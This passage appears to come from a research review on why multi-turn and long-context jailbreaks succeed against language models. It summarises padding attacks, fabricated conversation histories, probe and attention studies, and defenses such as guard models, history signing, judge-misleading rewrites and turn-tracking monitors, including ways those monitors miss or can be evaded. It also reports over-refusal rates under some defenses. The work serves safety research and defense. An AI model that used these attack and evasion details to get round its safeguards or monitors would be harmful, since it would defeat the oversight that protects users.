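The jailbreak instruction is the most serious limitation. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary instruction to be helpful, the early peak disappeared, and the attack success rate with harmful pairs was at most 2% on all six models up to about 16,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the rate rose to 92% on Qwen2.5 7B and 78% on Llama 3.1 70B, but it stayed below 5% on three of the other four models.

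These experiments used harmless filler only together with the jailbreak instruction, so they show that harmless text can make an existing jailbreak more effective, but not that it can jailbreak a model by itself.

### Relevant padding after the request

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) put a harmful request first and followed it with long, harmless passages about keywords taken from the request. The passages read like textbook or encyclopedia entries and didn't contain the answer. The prompts included no jailbreak instruction. The researchers tested this method on 80 requests from HarmBench.

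| Target | ASR without padding | ASR with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also tried padding with irrelevant web-page code, which had a much smaller effect. They suggest that relevant text draws the model's attention away from the harmful request, while irrelevant text gets little attention. Alternatively, a few pages of textbook prose may make the request look educational. In either case, the content of the padding matters, which weakens their broader claim that context length itself is a main cause of the loss of safety.

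Shah and colleagues used success rates measured for each request to calculate how an attacker should divide a fixed number of tokens between padding and repeated tries. With 10,000 tokens, the best choice was about 1,000 tokens of padding per try. A bare request takes about 100 tokens, so roughly nine padded tries were more likely to succeed at least once than 100 unpadded ones. The calculation leaves out the effort of writing the padding, which the attacker can reuse.

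Differences in method may explain why meaningless text worked in Kim and colleagues' study while irrelevant text did little in Shah and colleagues' study. Kim and colleagues added a jailbreak instruction, put the request after the filler and used longer prompts. They also never tested filler written to match each request, so they couldn't have found the advantage that Shah and colleagues found for it.

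Position probably explains part of the difference. In prompts of 20,000 tokens, Shah and colleagues' attack worked best with the request at the beginning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR fell steadily as they moved the request toward the end. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the harmful request normally comes last, after the long history. If anything, the haystack results suggest that adding length before the request doesn't help.

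Padding also makes the request a smaller part of the prompt, which could weaken refusal even if length had no effect. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of guard models, separates the two effects by repeating an unsafe passage until it fills the context, so the text gets longer without diluting the harmful part. A similar control for chat models would be useful, as would a test of relevant and irrelevant padding both before and after the request, with the same ordinary instruction throughout.

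### Newer models and long contexts

Newer models mostly still refuse openly harmful requests in long contexts. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) inserted 100 harmful requests into unrelated text from books and ended each prompt with a neutral request to describe the procedure. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and counted a reply as unsafe only if it received the maximum harm score.

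On average, 100% of replies were safe with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models stayed at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash fell the most, to 72% and then 55%.

Some of the safe replies may have come from models that overlooked the request. When Fu and colleagues gave the small open model gpt-oss 20B harmless requests in the same format, it identified 95% of them with no added text but only 75% at 64,000 tokens. The share of safe replies may therefore overstate how reliably models refuse in long contexts.

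Splitting the request into pieces had a much larger effect than adding text. When no single piece stated the whole request, the average share of safe replies was 55% without padding and 42% at 64,000 tokens. Splitting therefore lowered the average by 45 percentage points, and the extra length lowered it by another 13. All the pieces arrived in one prompt, so this wasn't a conversation, but it resembles gradual escalation in that the model has to infer the goal.

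Length can also make models refuse more. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful tasks for AI agents. When the padding was random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%. The final rate is 10% in the paper's abstract but half the original level in its results section.

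At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so the fall in refusals didn't make it more useful to an attacker. A model that can no longer follow its instructions may fail to refuse without being able to help. Kim and colleagues' results at 128,000 tokens therefore call for caution, because they told their judge that a reply agreeing to the request was probably harmful.

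In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of questions with a context of 2,000 tokens and 89.6% with 128,000. The questions contained false assumptions but weren't harmful, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreaks. Still, a longer context again made a model less willing to answer, contrary to a simple accumulation hypothesis.

### Whether ordinary attacks are long enough

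The longest prompts in Kim and colleagues' study, at about 128,000 tokens, were 47 times as long as the average MHJ conversation (about 2,700 tokens) and more than 100 times as long as the average flattened version (about 1,100). The way models behave near 128,000 tokens therefore can't explain why these conversations succeed.

Many-shot jailbreaking also needs a longer context. If 256 pairs take up nearly 70,000 tokens, each pair is about 270 tokens long. An average MHJ conversation would have space for about ten pairs. The five pairs that failed on Claude 2.0 would take up about 1,400 tokens.

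The early peak at 512 to 1,024 tokens is a better candidate, since many ordinary attacks reach that length. But it appeared only with a jailbreak instruction, and it depended on the filler. On Llama 3.1 70B, two pairs totalling about 500 tokens gave an ASR of 90% when harmless, 49% when harmful and 25% when meaningless. With essays as filler, the peak typically came between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens.

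A single harmless pair, about 250 tokens long, raised the ASR on that model from 3% to 83%. A single meaningless pair of about the same length raised it only to 5%. The increase seems to come more from the example of an assistant answering a question than from length.

Experiments on actual multi-turn attacks also suggest that length matters little. Flattening made the MHJ conversations much shorter without lowering the average attack success rate. Low-level repetition worked well, but its questions were relevant to the goal, while Cheng and colleagues' unrelated questions didn't help.

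Later turns may add little even when the attacker keeps trying. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), one model had 540 five-turn conversations in which it tried to persuade another to write an essay against a scientific consensus. The target had written such an essay in 6% of conversations by the end of the first turn, 22% by the end of the second and 26% by the end of the third. The last two turns together added about two percentage points. This slowdown is no evidence that refusal weakens as text accumulates, but it doesn't prove that the extra text had no effect, because the easiest cases succeed first.

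Length may still strengthen an attack that doesn't rely on length alone. Anil and colleagues found that adding another jailbreak technique reduced the number of pairs their attack needed, and Kim and colleagues found that harmless filler made their jailbreak instruction more effective at some lengths. A few thousand tokens of conversation could plausibly help a persuasive attacker in the same way.

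Length is more likely to matter for AI agents, because their records of tool use and earlier steps can grow very long. In initial experiments, Shah and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same request came within a long record of agent activity. To attribute this to length, they would need to compare the result with one from an equally long record of unrelated work.

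## Measurements inside the model

Most of the experiments so far measure a history's effect by the reply that follows it. With open models, researchers can also measure how a history changes the model's internal activity. In a successful attack, the usual signs of harm might disappear from that activity, or they might remain while the model answers anyway.

### Directions, projections and probes

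As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 3 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers run the model on texts they have labeled harmful or harmless and look for a consistent difference between the two sets of activations.

The simplest method subtracts the average activations for harmless text from the average for harmful text. The result is a direction, and a projection measures how far a new text's activations lie along it. Suppose each token's activations were just two numbers, with averages of (1, 1) for harmless text and (3, 1) for harmful text. A new token at (1.5, 4) would be a quarter of the way from harmless to harmful. Its second number wouldn't affect the result, because the two averages have the same second number.

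A probe is a small classifier trained on the same labeled activations, and it can pick up more complicated patterns. Both methods measure resemblance to the training examples. If those examples were all single requests, a long conversation might look different for reasons unrelated to harm.

### The same reply after different histories

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used probes to study Crescendo on Llama 3 8B and on RR, the hardened version that red-teamers had attacked in the MHJ study.

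The researchers trained the probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless examples, each a single request with its reply. The probes classified over 99% of the test tokens correctly. However, the researchers appear to have split the data by token, so tokens from the same reply could be in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then took five successful Crescendo conversations that they had conducted by hand. They kept each final reply word for word, changed what came before it, and measured the share of the reply's tokens that the probe classified as harmful. This share usually fell sharply when they added one earlier exchange to the last user message, and it tended to keep falling as they added more. The reply looked more like the harmless examples after the full conversation, and much more harmful when a direct request for the prohibited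 content replaced the conversation.

They suggest that Crescendo works because no single message contains an openly harmful request, so the model's activations stay close to those for harmless text at every step. The sharp early drop also fits the finding by Wei and colleagues that many attacks need only their most recent turns.

The comparison with the direct request changes both the history and the last message. Adding earlier turns to the same last message isolates the effect of the history better, but this test has no control with an unrelated history of equal length. The last message may also make little sense without the earlier turns. In one conversation, it is a short question whose pronouns refer to them. Since all five attacks succeeded, we can't tell whether failed attacks would show the same shift.

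Two further tests examined the role of the assistant's earlier replies. Flattening the conversation into one user message gave nearly identical probe results, and four of the five flattened attacks still worked on RR. Blocking the final reply from drawing on the earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations. It had much less effect in others, where the user's messages probably caused most of the shift.

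The researchers also ran automated Crescendo attacks on ten harmful goals, with 20 attempts per goal and up to ten turns per attempt. The ASR was 64.2% on the original model and 54.2% on RR. RR's developers had reported an average ASR of 3.8% for single-turn attacks, but they used different goals and judges, so the gap of about 50 points isn't a precise measure of what conversation adds. The probe results suggest that the defense reduced Crescendo's ASR by only ten points because RR had learned to disrupt the activations that harmful single requests produce, and Crescendo's final replies produce different ones.

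### Signs of harm and signs of refusal

In the STAR study, Li and colleagues projected Llama 3 8B's activations onto a direction associated with refusing. The projection was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. Tang and colleagues, who developed GRAF, report a similar shift.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's earlier compliant replies, but about 94% of it had occurred by the end of the first turn. STAR's first message contains a role and a softened request, so its wording may explain most of the decline.

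The projection is also a poor predictor of which attacks succeed. It stayed well above zero under X-Teaming and ActorAttack, yet on HarmBench they succeeded against this model 85.5% and 79.0% of the time, compared with 89.0% for STAR. Li and colleagues add that harmless technical discussions and creative writing also produce low values.

Husieva and Alvarez studied Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found that harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones inside the models as attacks progressed. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The direction that separated harmful from harmless conversations was only weakly related to the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that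 multi-turn attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

The Crescendo study measured something different, which could explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a probe trained on single requests to examine the tokens of the final reply. Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message, and their clearest results came from directions learned from multi-turn conversations. The first method could easily classify a conversation as harmless when the second would classify it as harmful.

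The separation may also grow simply because later messages state the harmful goal more openly, a possibility Husieva and Alvarez mention. The harmless test conversations also covered different subjects from the attacks. They started from questions about things like the Hollywood Walk of Fame or rust on a bicycle, so the two groups may have become easier to distinguish as the conversations went deeper into their subjects.

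### Attention to the final request

Attention weights measure how much a model draws on each earlier token when it writes a new one. Du, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting*, used these weights to compare successful and failed attacks. They ran 100 five-turn conversations on Llama 2 7B, each escalating from a harmless question to a harmful one, and judged by hand that 22 had succeeded. They then averaged the weights across all layers and added them up for each message.

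The final harmful request received significantly less attention in successful attacks than in failed ones (p = 4.4 × 10⁻⁷). In both groups, the user's middle messages received almost no attention, while the assistant's earlier replies received more. Du and colleagues also give an example in which the user asks for help with a fictional theft. When the request came at the end of a conversation instead of alone, attention to "heirloom" fell from 11% to 2%, and attention to "heist" from 7% to 3%. They suggest that the model refuses only if such words receive enough attention.

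But attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so adding almost any text leaves less for each word. Showing that the attack's content mattered would require comparing the example with an equally long conversation about something else. The comparison between successful and failed attacks is better, because every conversation had five turns. Even so, the failed ones may have contained more short refusals, which would make them shorter and leave more attention for the final request.

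Du and colleagues also measured attention while the model was writing its reply. Refusing and answering may call for attention to different parts of the conversation, so the difference in attention could be a result of compliance rather than its cause. Measuring attention just before the reply begins would help rule this out.

They then built an attack called ASJA, which fabricates conversation histories and favors those that reduce the model's attention to the final request. On AdvBench requests, it succeeded against Llama 2 57.7% of the time by the looser of two scoring rules, compared with 28.9% for PAIR. But ASJA also inserts compliant replies written by an uncensored model. Without a test of the same search guided by a different score, we can't tell how much the shift in attention contributed.

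### Whether a gradient signal survives the conversation

A gradient measures how small changes to a model's parameters would affect the probability of a given output. GradSafe, a detector, adds "Sure" after a request and calculates the gradient for that reply. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients in certain parameters, so GradSafe scores a new request by how closely its gradient matches theirs.

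In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026) extended this method to conversations. They scored the user's messages one at a time, in overlapping groups, or all together, and kept the highest score for each conversation. They compared the 537 human jailbreaks in MHJ and 149 successful Crescendo attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat. The table shows how well the scores separated attacks from ordinary conversations, measured by AUROC.

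| User messages scored together | MHJ, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | MHJ, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Seven | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the signal was still partly present in the human jailbreaks, but scoring more messages together weakened it. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute it. This doesn't seem to happen on Qwen, where separation was poor throughout and slightly better when all the messages were scored together.

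The detector scored Crescendo's messages no higher than ordinary ones individually, and lower when combined. For comparison, the same experiment included plain requests for 51 other goals on which the attack software had failed. The AUROC for these requests, calculated from the published figures, was about 0.83, so the detector works on plain requests of this kind but not on Crescendo's indirect messages.

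The results also depend on which harmless conversations are used for comparison. The three-message version reached 0.98 on MHJ against 183 harmless conversations written by a language model. The threshold that worked best there wrongly flagged 8.7% of those conversations, but 90.9% of real harmless conversations.

These experiments can't show whether taking part in a conversation weakens the signal inside the model. The detector omits the assistant's replies and joins the user's messages into one text, so the model never processes the actual conversation. The Crescendo result may simply mean that most of the harmful content is in the replies, as one would expect from an attack that builds on what the target writes.

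### Repeating the measurements on edited histories

Like ASR, activations measured in ordinary attacks can't separate the accumulation hypothesis from the organization hypothesis. To help separate them, researchers could use the same controls, keeping the final request fixed and measuring activations just before the reply. They could then compare the activations after four histories: the original, a shuffled version, a flattened version and a harmless history of the same length.

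Researchers have run parts of this test. Flattening barely changed the probe results in the Crescendo study, but Husieva and Alvarez found that it generally made harmful conversations harder to distinguish from harmless ones. Li and colleagues came closest to the shuffling test in their experiment with STAR, but they measured only compliance.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared fabricated histories with a live conversation, though they studied factual accuracy instead of harm. They found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones, then measured it during a conversation about whether the model was conscious. By the end, false answers to questions about the model's consciousness scored as more factual than true ones along this direction, while answers to general science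 questions changed little. Replaying another model's conversation had much the same effect as holding a similar one live.

The amount of text doesn't explain the results well. In a scripted debate between two AI models, the measurement moved back and forth as the speaker changed, even though the history kept growing. Science-fiction stories also had much less effect than conversations in which the model appeared to have taken part. However, the stories also differed in content, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, and the researchers tried only a few conversations.

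Their findings also complicate the use of probes. If a direction can reverse during a conversation, a probe trained on short texts may measure something else by the tenth turn. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may have detected some difference other than harmfulness.

### Restoring the original activations

To show that the change in activations causes the model to comply, researchers have to alter the activations directly, since even a complete set of edited histories wouldn't show this. They can leave the text of a successful attack alone, restore the activations that normally accompany refusal, and see whether the model refuses. A random change of the same size serves as a control, since any large disturbance might disrupt the answer.

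Changing a model's activations has restored refusal in some single-turn attacks. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks that write the opening of the model's reply for it. Restoring the refusal-related activations during the first half of the reply raised the refusal rate from about 0% to 74%, while a random change left it at 0%. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) used a similar design for role-play, adding back the difference between the model's activations with and without the role-play.

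The closest multi-turn experiment is by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had models play 275 roles and calculated a direction from the average role toward the model's usual assistant behavior. They then prevented activations from moving too far from the assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the direction and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection ⟨h, v⟩ is below τ, the formula raises it to τ, and otherwise it leaves h unchanged.

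This limit reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona, without lowering scores on tests of ability. Lu and colleagues also replayed the user's side of several long conversations with the limit in place, and the replies became less harmful. In one of the original conversations, Qwen 3 32B had played a broker of illegal financial information. With the limit, it still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

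In these replays, the limit applied throughout the conversation and the model wrote new replies, so the history had also become safer by the last request. The replays therefore can't separate the limit's direct effect on the final reply from the effect of a safer history. A stricter test would keep the original history and apply the limit only from the start of the final reply.

The same conversation also suggests that a longer history can restore refusal. Without the limit, a series of ordinary how-to questions gradually brought Qwen back toward its usual assistant behavior. It had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the runs. A simple accumulation hypothesis predicts the opposite, though this is a single case.

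In ordinary multi-turn conversations, the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the direction. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. But they didn't include the previous position in their calculation, and the user's messages depended on the earlier conversation.

To apply this method to Crescendo, researchers could restore activations at the final reply in the original, flattened and shuffled versions of the same attack. They would need to calculate the change from conversations of similar length, because Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

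## What each explanation implies for defenses

Besides restoring a model's activations, a company that runs a chat model can stop jailbreaks by training the model differently, screening its conversations, controlling what enters the history, or limiting how often a user can retry. Which of these will help depends partly on why multi-turn jailbreaks work.

| Possible cause | Defense aimed at it | An attack it would miss |
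|---|---|---|
| The combined text | A guard model that reads the whole conversation | Questions spread over several conversations |
| False assistant replies | Keeping or verifying the history on the server | A real conversation, or the same replies pasted into a user message |
| The attacker's adaptation | Replies that mislead the attacker's judge | Messages prepared on another model |
| The number of attempts | Limits on retries and restarts | An attack that works the first time |
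| Length | Refusal training and testing in long contexts | A short attack |
| The order of turns | A monitor that tracks how the conversation develops | The same requests flattened into one message |

### Screening the whole conversation

If the risk comes from the accumulated text, a guard model should read all of it. In practice, guard models often use the extra text poorly.

Gibbs and colleagues tested two guards on the coded attacks they had sent both whole and in pieces. One was NeMo Guardrails, an existing toolkit that screens messages with a language model, and the other was a simpler judge of their own. Each ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. For attacks in pieces, the guard read either one message at a time or the whole conversation, and an attack counted as blocked if the guard flagged any message. The last two columns show false alarms on harmless coded requests, also sent in pieces.

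| Guard | Missed, in pieces, one message at a time | Missed, in pieces, with the conversation | Missed, whole | False alarms, ordinary requests | False alarms, requests with toxic words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 62.2% | 50.0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| NeMo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 51.8% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Own judge, GPT-3.5 | 5.2% | 17.5% | 27.2% | 6.4% | 77.1% |
| Own judge, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 35.7% |

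On GPT-3.5, both guards missed more attacks when they could read the conversation. NeMo on GPT-4 caught every attack that was split into pieces, but it also flagged nearly every harmless request, so its perfect score is little evidence that it can tell the two apart. The judge on GPT-4 did much better. Its main weakness was that it flagged over a third of the harmless requests that contained toxic words, such as a question about preventing domestic abuse.

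The scoring rule explains some of the difference between the two formats, because an attack split across several messages gives the guard more messages to flag. A guard that flagged a third of all messages at random would catch a third of the attacks sent in a single message, but it would flag at least one message in 96% of eight-message conversations, harmful or not.

The GPT-3.5 judge is an example of a guard that works for the wrong reason. When it checked one message at a time, it missed only 5.2% of the attacks split across messages. No single message contained both the coded request and the full key, so the judge can't have identified what the attacker was asking for. It was probably reacting to individual words, as Gibbs and colleagues suspect, which would also explain its 77.1% false-alarm rate.

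Ha and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Llama Guard 3 on the human jailbreaks in MHJ. The guard missed 66.1% of the original conversations, but only 56.6% of those flattened with bullets and 58.5% of those flattened with numbers or as code. Flattening therefore made the attacks easier to catch, by about eight to ten percentage points. At least one of the three flattened versions got past the guard 71.0% of the time, so flattening helps only an attacker who tries all three formats. Ha and colleagues nevertheless conclude that flattened attacks evade guards better. Their test included no harmless conversations, so the guard may just flag long lists more readily.

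Giving a guard more of the conversation can also make it less accurate. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested four language models as guards, both with the full conversation and with only the last five turns. They report F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.42 with the full conversation and 0.51 with the last five turns, and GPT-5 nano scored 0.58 and 0.65. The other two did about equally well either way. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that harmless early turns dilute the signs of an attack.

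This fits the finding that many attacks need only their last few messages. However, an attacker can easily evade a guard that reads only the last five turns by putting the incriminating material in an earlier one. Running the guard twice, once on the recent turns and once on the whole conversation, would close this gap, but it would require more computing and probably produce more false alarms.

Some attacks contain no openly harmful passage for a guard to find. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that collect dangerous information through a series of harmless-looking questions. They gave Llama Guard 3 the history, the latest question and the proposed reply, and it missed 99.8% of the attacks. Qwen3Guard missed 78.8%. Having another model summarize the conversation first barely changed either result (99.0% and 81.5%). Seeing the whole conversation is evidently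 not enough if the guard hasn't been trained to consider the combined information in the answers.

### Verifying the assistant's turns

Attacks that fabricate conversation history, such as the Context Compliance Attack, depend on the company accepting assistant replies that its model never wrote. This is mostly a problem for APIs.

One remedy is to keep the conversation on the company's server and accept nothing from the programmer except the next user message. Another lets the programmer keep the conversation but makes forgery detectable:

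1. The server computes a short code from each reply, everything that came before it, and a secret key.
2. It sends the code to the programmer along with the reply.
3. When the programmer sends the conversation back, the server computes the codes again.
4. If any code doesn't match, the server rejects the history.

The code has to cover the earlier turns as well as the reply. Otherwise an attacker could assemble a false history from genuine replies to different questions. This protection would block the borrowed Qwen histories described earlier, because the other models' servers never issued codes for them.

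Strict verification would stop developers from editing histories even when they have good reasons, such as shortening a long conversation, deleting a customer's personal details, correcting a mistake, or adding sample exchanges that show the model what format to use. It would also stop them from switching to another company's model halfway through a conversation. Editing can improve the model's answers too, as the experiments with blanked replies showed.

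A company could compromise by accepting edited histories but screening any unverified assistant reply as if the user had written it. Labeling such replies as unverified would probably be less effective, since models seem to identify a speaker more by style than by label.

It's unclear how much verifying the conversation history would improve security. An attacker who can't forge an assistant turn can paste the same text into a user message. In the Response Attack experiments, this lowered the average attack success rate by only about four points. ContextualJailbreak's success rate fell more, but its search had favored the original format. Verification also wouldn't stop Crescendo, because its history is genuine.

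A server also cannot verify what users say about themselves. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) addresses such unverified context with a separate model that checks each message before the target receives it. One check applies "zero-trust" rules to the context, and two others cover the user's intent and consistency. A fourth check screens the target's reply.

### Misleading the attacker's judge

Many automated attacks use a judge's score for each reply to track their progress. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that interferes with this feedback. A small language model rewrites every reply before the user receives it, keeping the meaning but wording it to look more harmful to a judge. Another model then checks that the original and the rewrite each imply the other. If they don't, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.

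Suppose the library reader uses a program that scores each reply by how much of the mystery it gives away. The assistant says something harmless about alibis, and D-Judge rewrites it to seem revealing. The program may give the reply the top score and stop, even though the reader has learned nothing. Or it may continue, but base its next question on an unproductive line of inquiry.

Gong and colleagues trained the rewriter on replies that had the same meaning but received different harm scores from Llama Guard, teaching it to turn the milder-looking version into the more harmful-looking one. They then tested the defense with GPT-4o as the target and 159 requests from HarmBench.

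| Defense | Crescendo | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-in-the-door | X-Teaming | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 75.5% | 37.1% | 24.1% | 73.0% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.7% | 54.1% | 20.1% | 15.1% | 58.0% | 40.4% |
| Neural Barrier Function | 75.5% | 64.2% | 28.9% | 17.7% | 64.8% | 50.2% |
| Temporal Context Awareness | 76.1% | 73.6% | 34.0% | 19.5% | 67.7% | 54.2% |
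| D-Judge | 12.0% | 6.3% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 17.0% | 8.6% |

D-Judge cut the average ASR far more than the other defenses did. Some of the reduction comes from attacks that stopped too soon because their judge had marked them as successful. When Gong and colleagues made X-Teaming continue despite the judge's result, its ASR under D-Judge rose from 17.0% to 30.8%. Early stopping therefore accounts for about a quarter of the original 56-point reduction.

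The remaining reduction suggests that these attacks depend heavily on accurate feedback. A version of D-Judge that made replies look less harmful also worked, lowering X-Teaming's ASR to 34.8%, so the direction of the error isn't essential. But if the rewritten replies also became part of the target's history, the experiment changed what the target read as well as the attacker's feedback.

The scoring may also favor the defense. Gong and colleagues judged success by the target's original reply when the attack ended. If an attacker received a harmful answer on the third turn, failed to recognize it and moved on to something harmless, the attack could count as a failure. But D-Judge preserves meaning, so a person could still find the harmful answer in the log.

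D-Judge is less effective when the attacker uses a better judge. In a separate test with a stricter scoring prompt, it reduced X-Teaming's ASR from 51.6% to 6.4% when GPT-4o was the attacker's judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when GPT-5.4 was. Human red-teamers read the replies themselves, so D-Judge would probably mislead them less. Gong and colleagues also say D-Judge is unlikely to work against messages an attacker has perfected on another model. SEMA's prewritten attacks would be a natural way to test this.

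Rewriting every reply has drawbacks for ordinary users. The average score on a test of multi-turn conversation fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10 when graded by a language model, but scores barely changed on a test of following instructions that doesn't rely on a model's grading. In ordinary conversations, the rewriter needed 1.5 tries on average, which would add about four seconds to a 500-token reply.

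D-Judge also worked against attacks that don't use conversation history. It cut the ASR of PAIR, which repeatedly refines a single message, from 64.0% to 30.0%. Feedback evidently helps an attacker find an effective message whether or not the target remembers earlier tries, so limiting the number of tries should help against both single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

### Monitors that follow the conversation

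If the risk comes from how a conversation develops, a defense needs to track that development. Researchers have built monitors that do this in quite different ways.

Shen and colleagues designed a defense called TurnGate, which tries to block a conversation at the first turn where the reply would give a capable person enough information to carry out the harmful goal. Blocking earlier may cut off a harmless user, and blocking later is useless. After the target model writes a reply, and before the user receives it, TurnGate reads the entire conversation, including the new question and the proposed reply, and either passes the reply or blocks it.

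For training, they needed conversations with that turn marked. They ran an automated attacker on 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, and checked after every reply whether it had gathered enough. They also created conversations about 400 harmless goals with similar vocabulary. Each goal had 20 conversations, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless ones. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to copy the correct decisions, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for passing harmless replies and blocking at the right moment, and to penalize it for mistakes.

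| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked on the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reading questions and replies | 82.6% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the questions | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained without the marked turns | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

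TurnGate stopped about 82% of the attacks, including those it blocked early. It also blocked 16.6% of the harmless conversations, but these were deliberately similar to the attacks, so the rate in everyday use would presumably be lower.

Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor has to read the replies, because the same questions can be safe or dangerous depending on how much the target model reveals. The argument is sound, but their results don't isolate the benefit of reading the replies. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks with the replies than without them. Retraining TurnGate on the questions alone would be a fairer test.

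Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, took a different approach that needs no training. They prompt a language model to make three judgments:

- It scores the current message from 1 to 5 for risk.
- It reads the history and decides whether the conversation as a whole is safe.
- It decides whether the last reply could help someone cause harm later.

A formula combines them into a single score for turn i:

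F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · Ω

R is the risk of the current message. Ω is zero if the history and the last reply both seemed safe on the previous turn, and positive if either didn't. The factor in front of Ω shrinks as R rises, so the history matters most when the current message looks harmless. If the score hasn't fallen over three turns in a row, THRD adds a penalty. The target answers normally up to a score of 2.0, answers with safety restrictions up to 3.5, and refuses above that.

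Suppose the library reader's question about the house scores 3. With a clean history, F is also 3, and the assistant answers cautiously. If earlier turns had raised Ω to 1.6, F would be 3 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 3.8, and the assistant would refuse. THRD would then refuse every later request in that conversation.

THRD cut the ASR of X-Teaming on HarmBench from 100% to 4.0% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% for Llama 3 8B. Across all eight combinations of target, attack and test set, the ASR with THRD was between 0.2% and 4.0%. Over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, rose from 9.6% to 12.4% for Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% for Llama.

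Slowness is a serious drawback. The three judgments took about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama, mostly because one of them rereads the history.

DeepContext, the monitor by Albrethsen and colleagues, avoids rereading by keeping a running summary. They work for Highflame, a company that sells AI security software. Their monitor works in three steps:

1. A small language model converts each user message into a list of numbers, eₜ, that emphasizes signs of an attack.
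2. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, combines this list with its previous state to produce a new state: hₜ = RNN(hₜ₋₁, eₜ).
3. A classifier reads both the new state and the current message's list, and estimates the probability of harm.

The classifier also reads eₜ directly, so an openly harmful message can trigger it even after a harmless history. Processing each turn takes 19 milliseconds, however long the conversation is.

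On 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations, DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of the other guards. But the attacks were longer than the harmless conversations, with a median of seven turns against four. This helps a monitor that can raise an alarm on every turn, because it has more chances to flag an attack. It also helps a monitor that has learned to associate length with attacks. The comparison would have been stronger if the harmless conversations had been as long as the attacks.

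### How much these monitors depend on order

A monitor that reads the conversation history may succeed just because it finds incriminating content in earlier messages, so its success doesn't show that the order of turns matters.

Ma and colleagues tested whether THRD's history check uses the order of the conversation by shuffling the history before the check and changing nothing else. Under Tempest, an attack that explores many branches of a conversation, the attack success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. They take this as confirmation that the check uses order.

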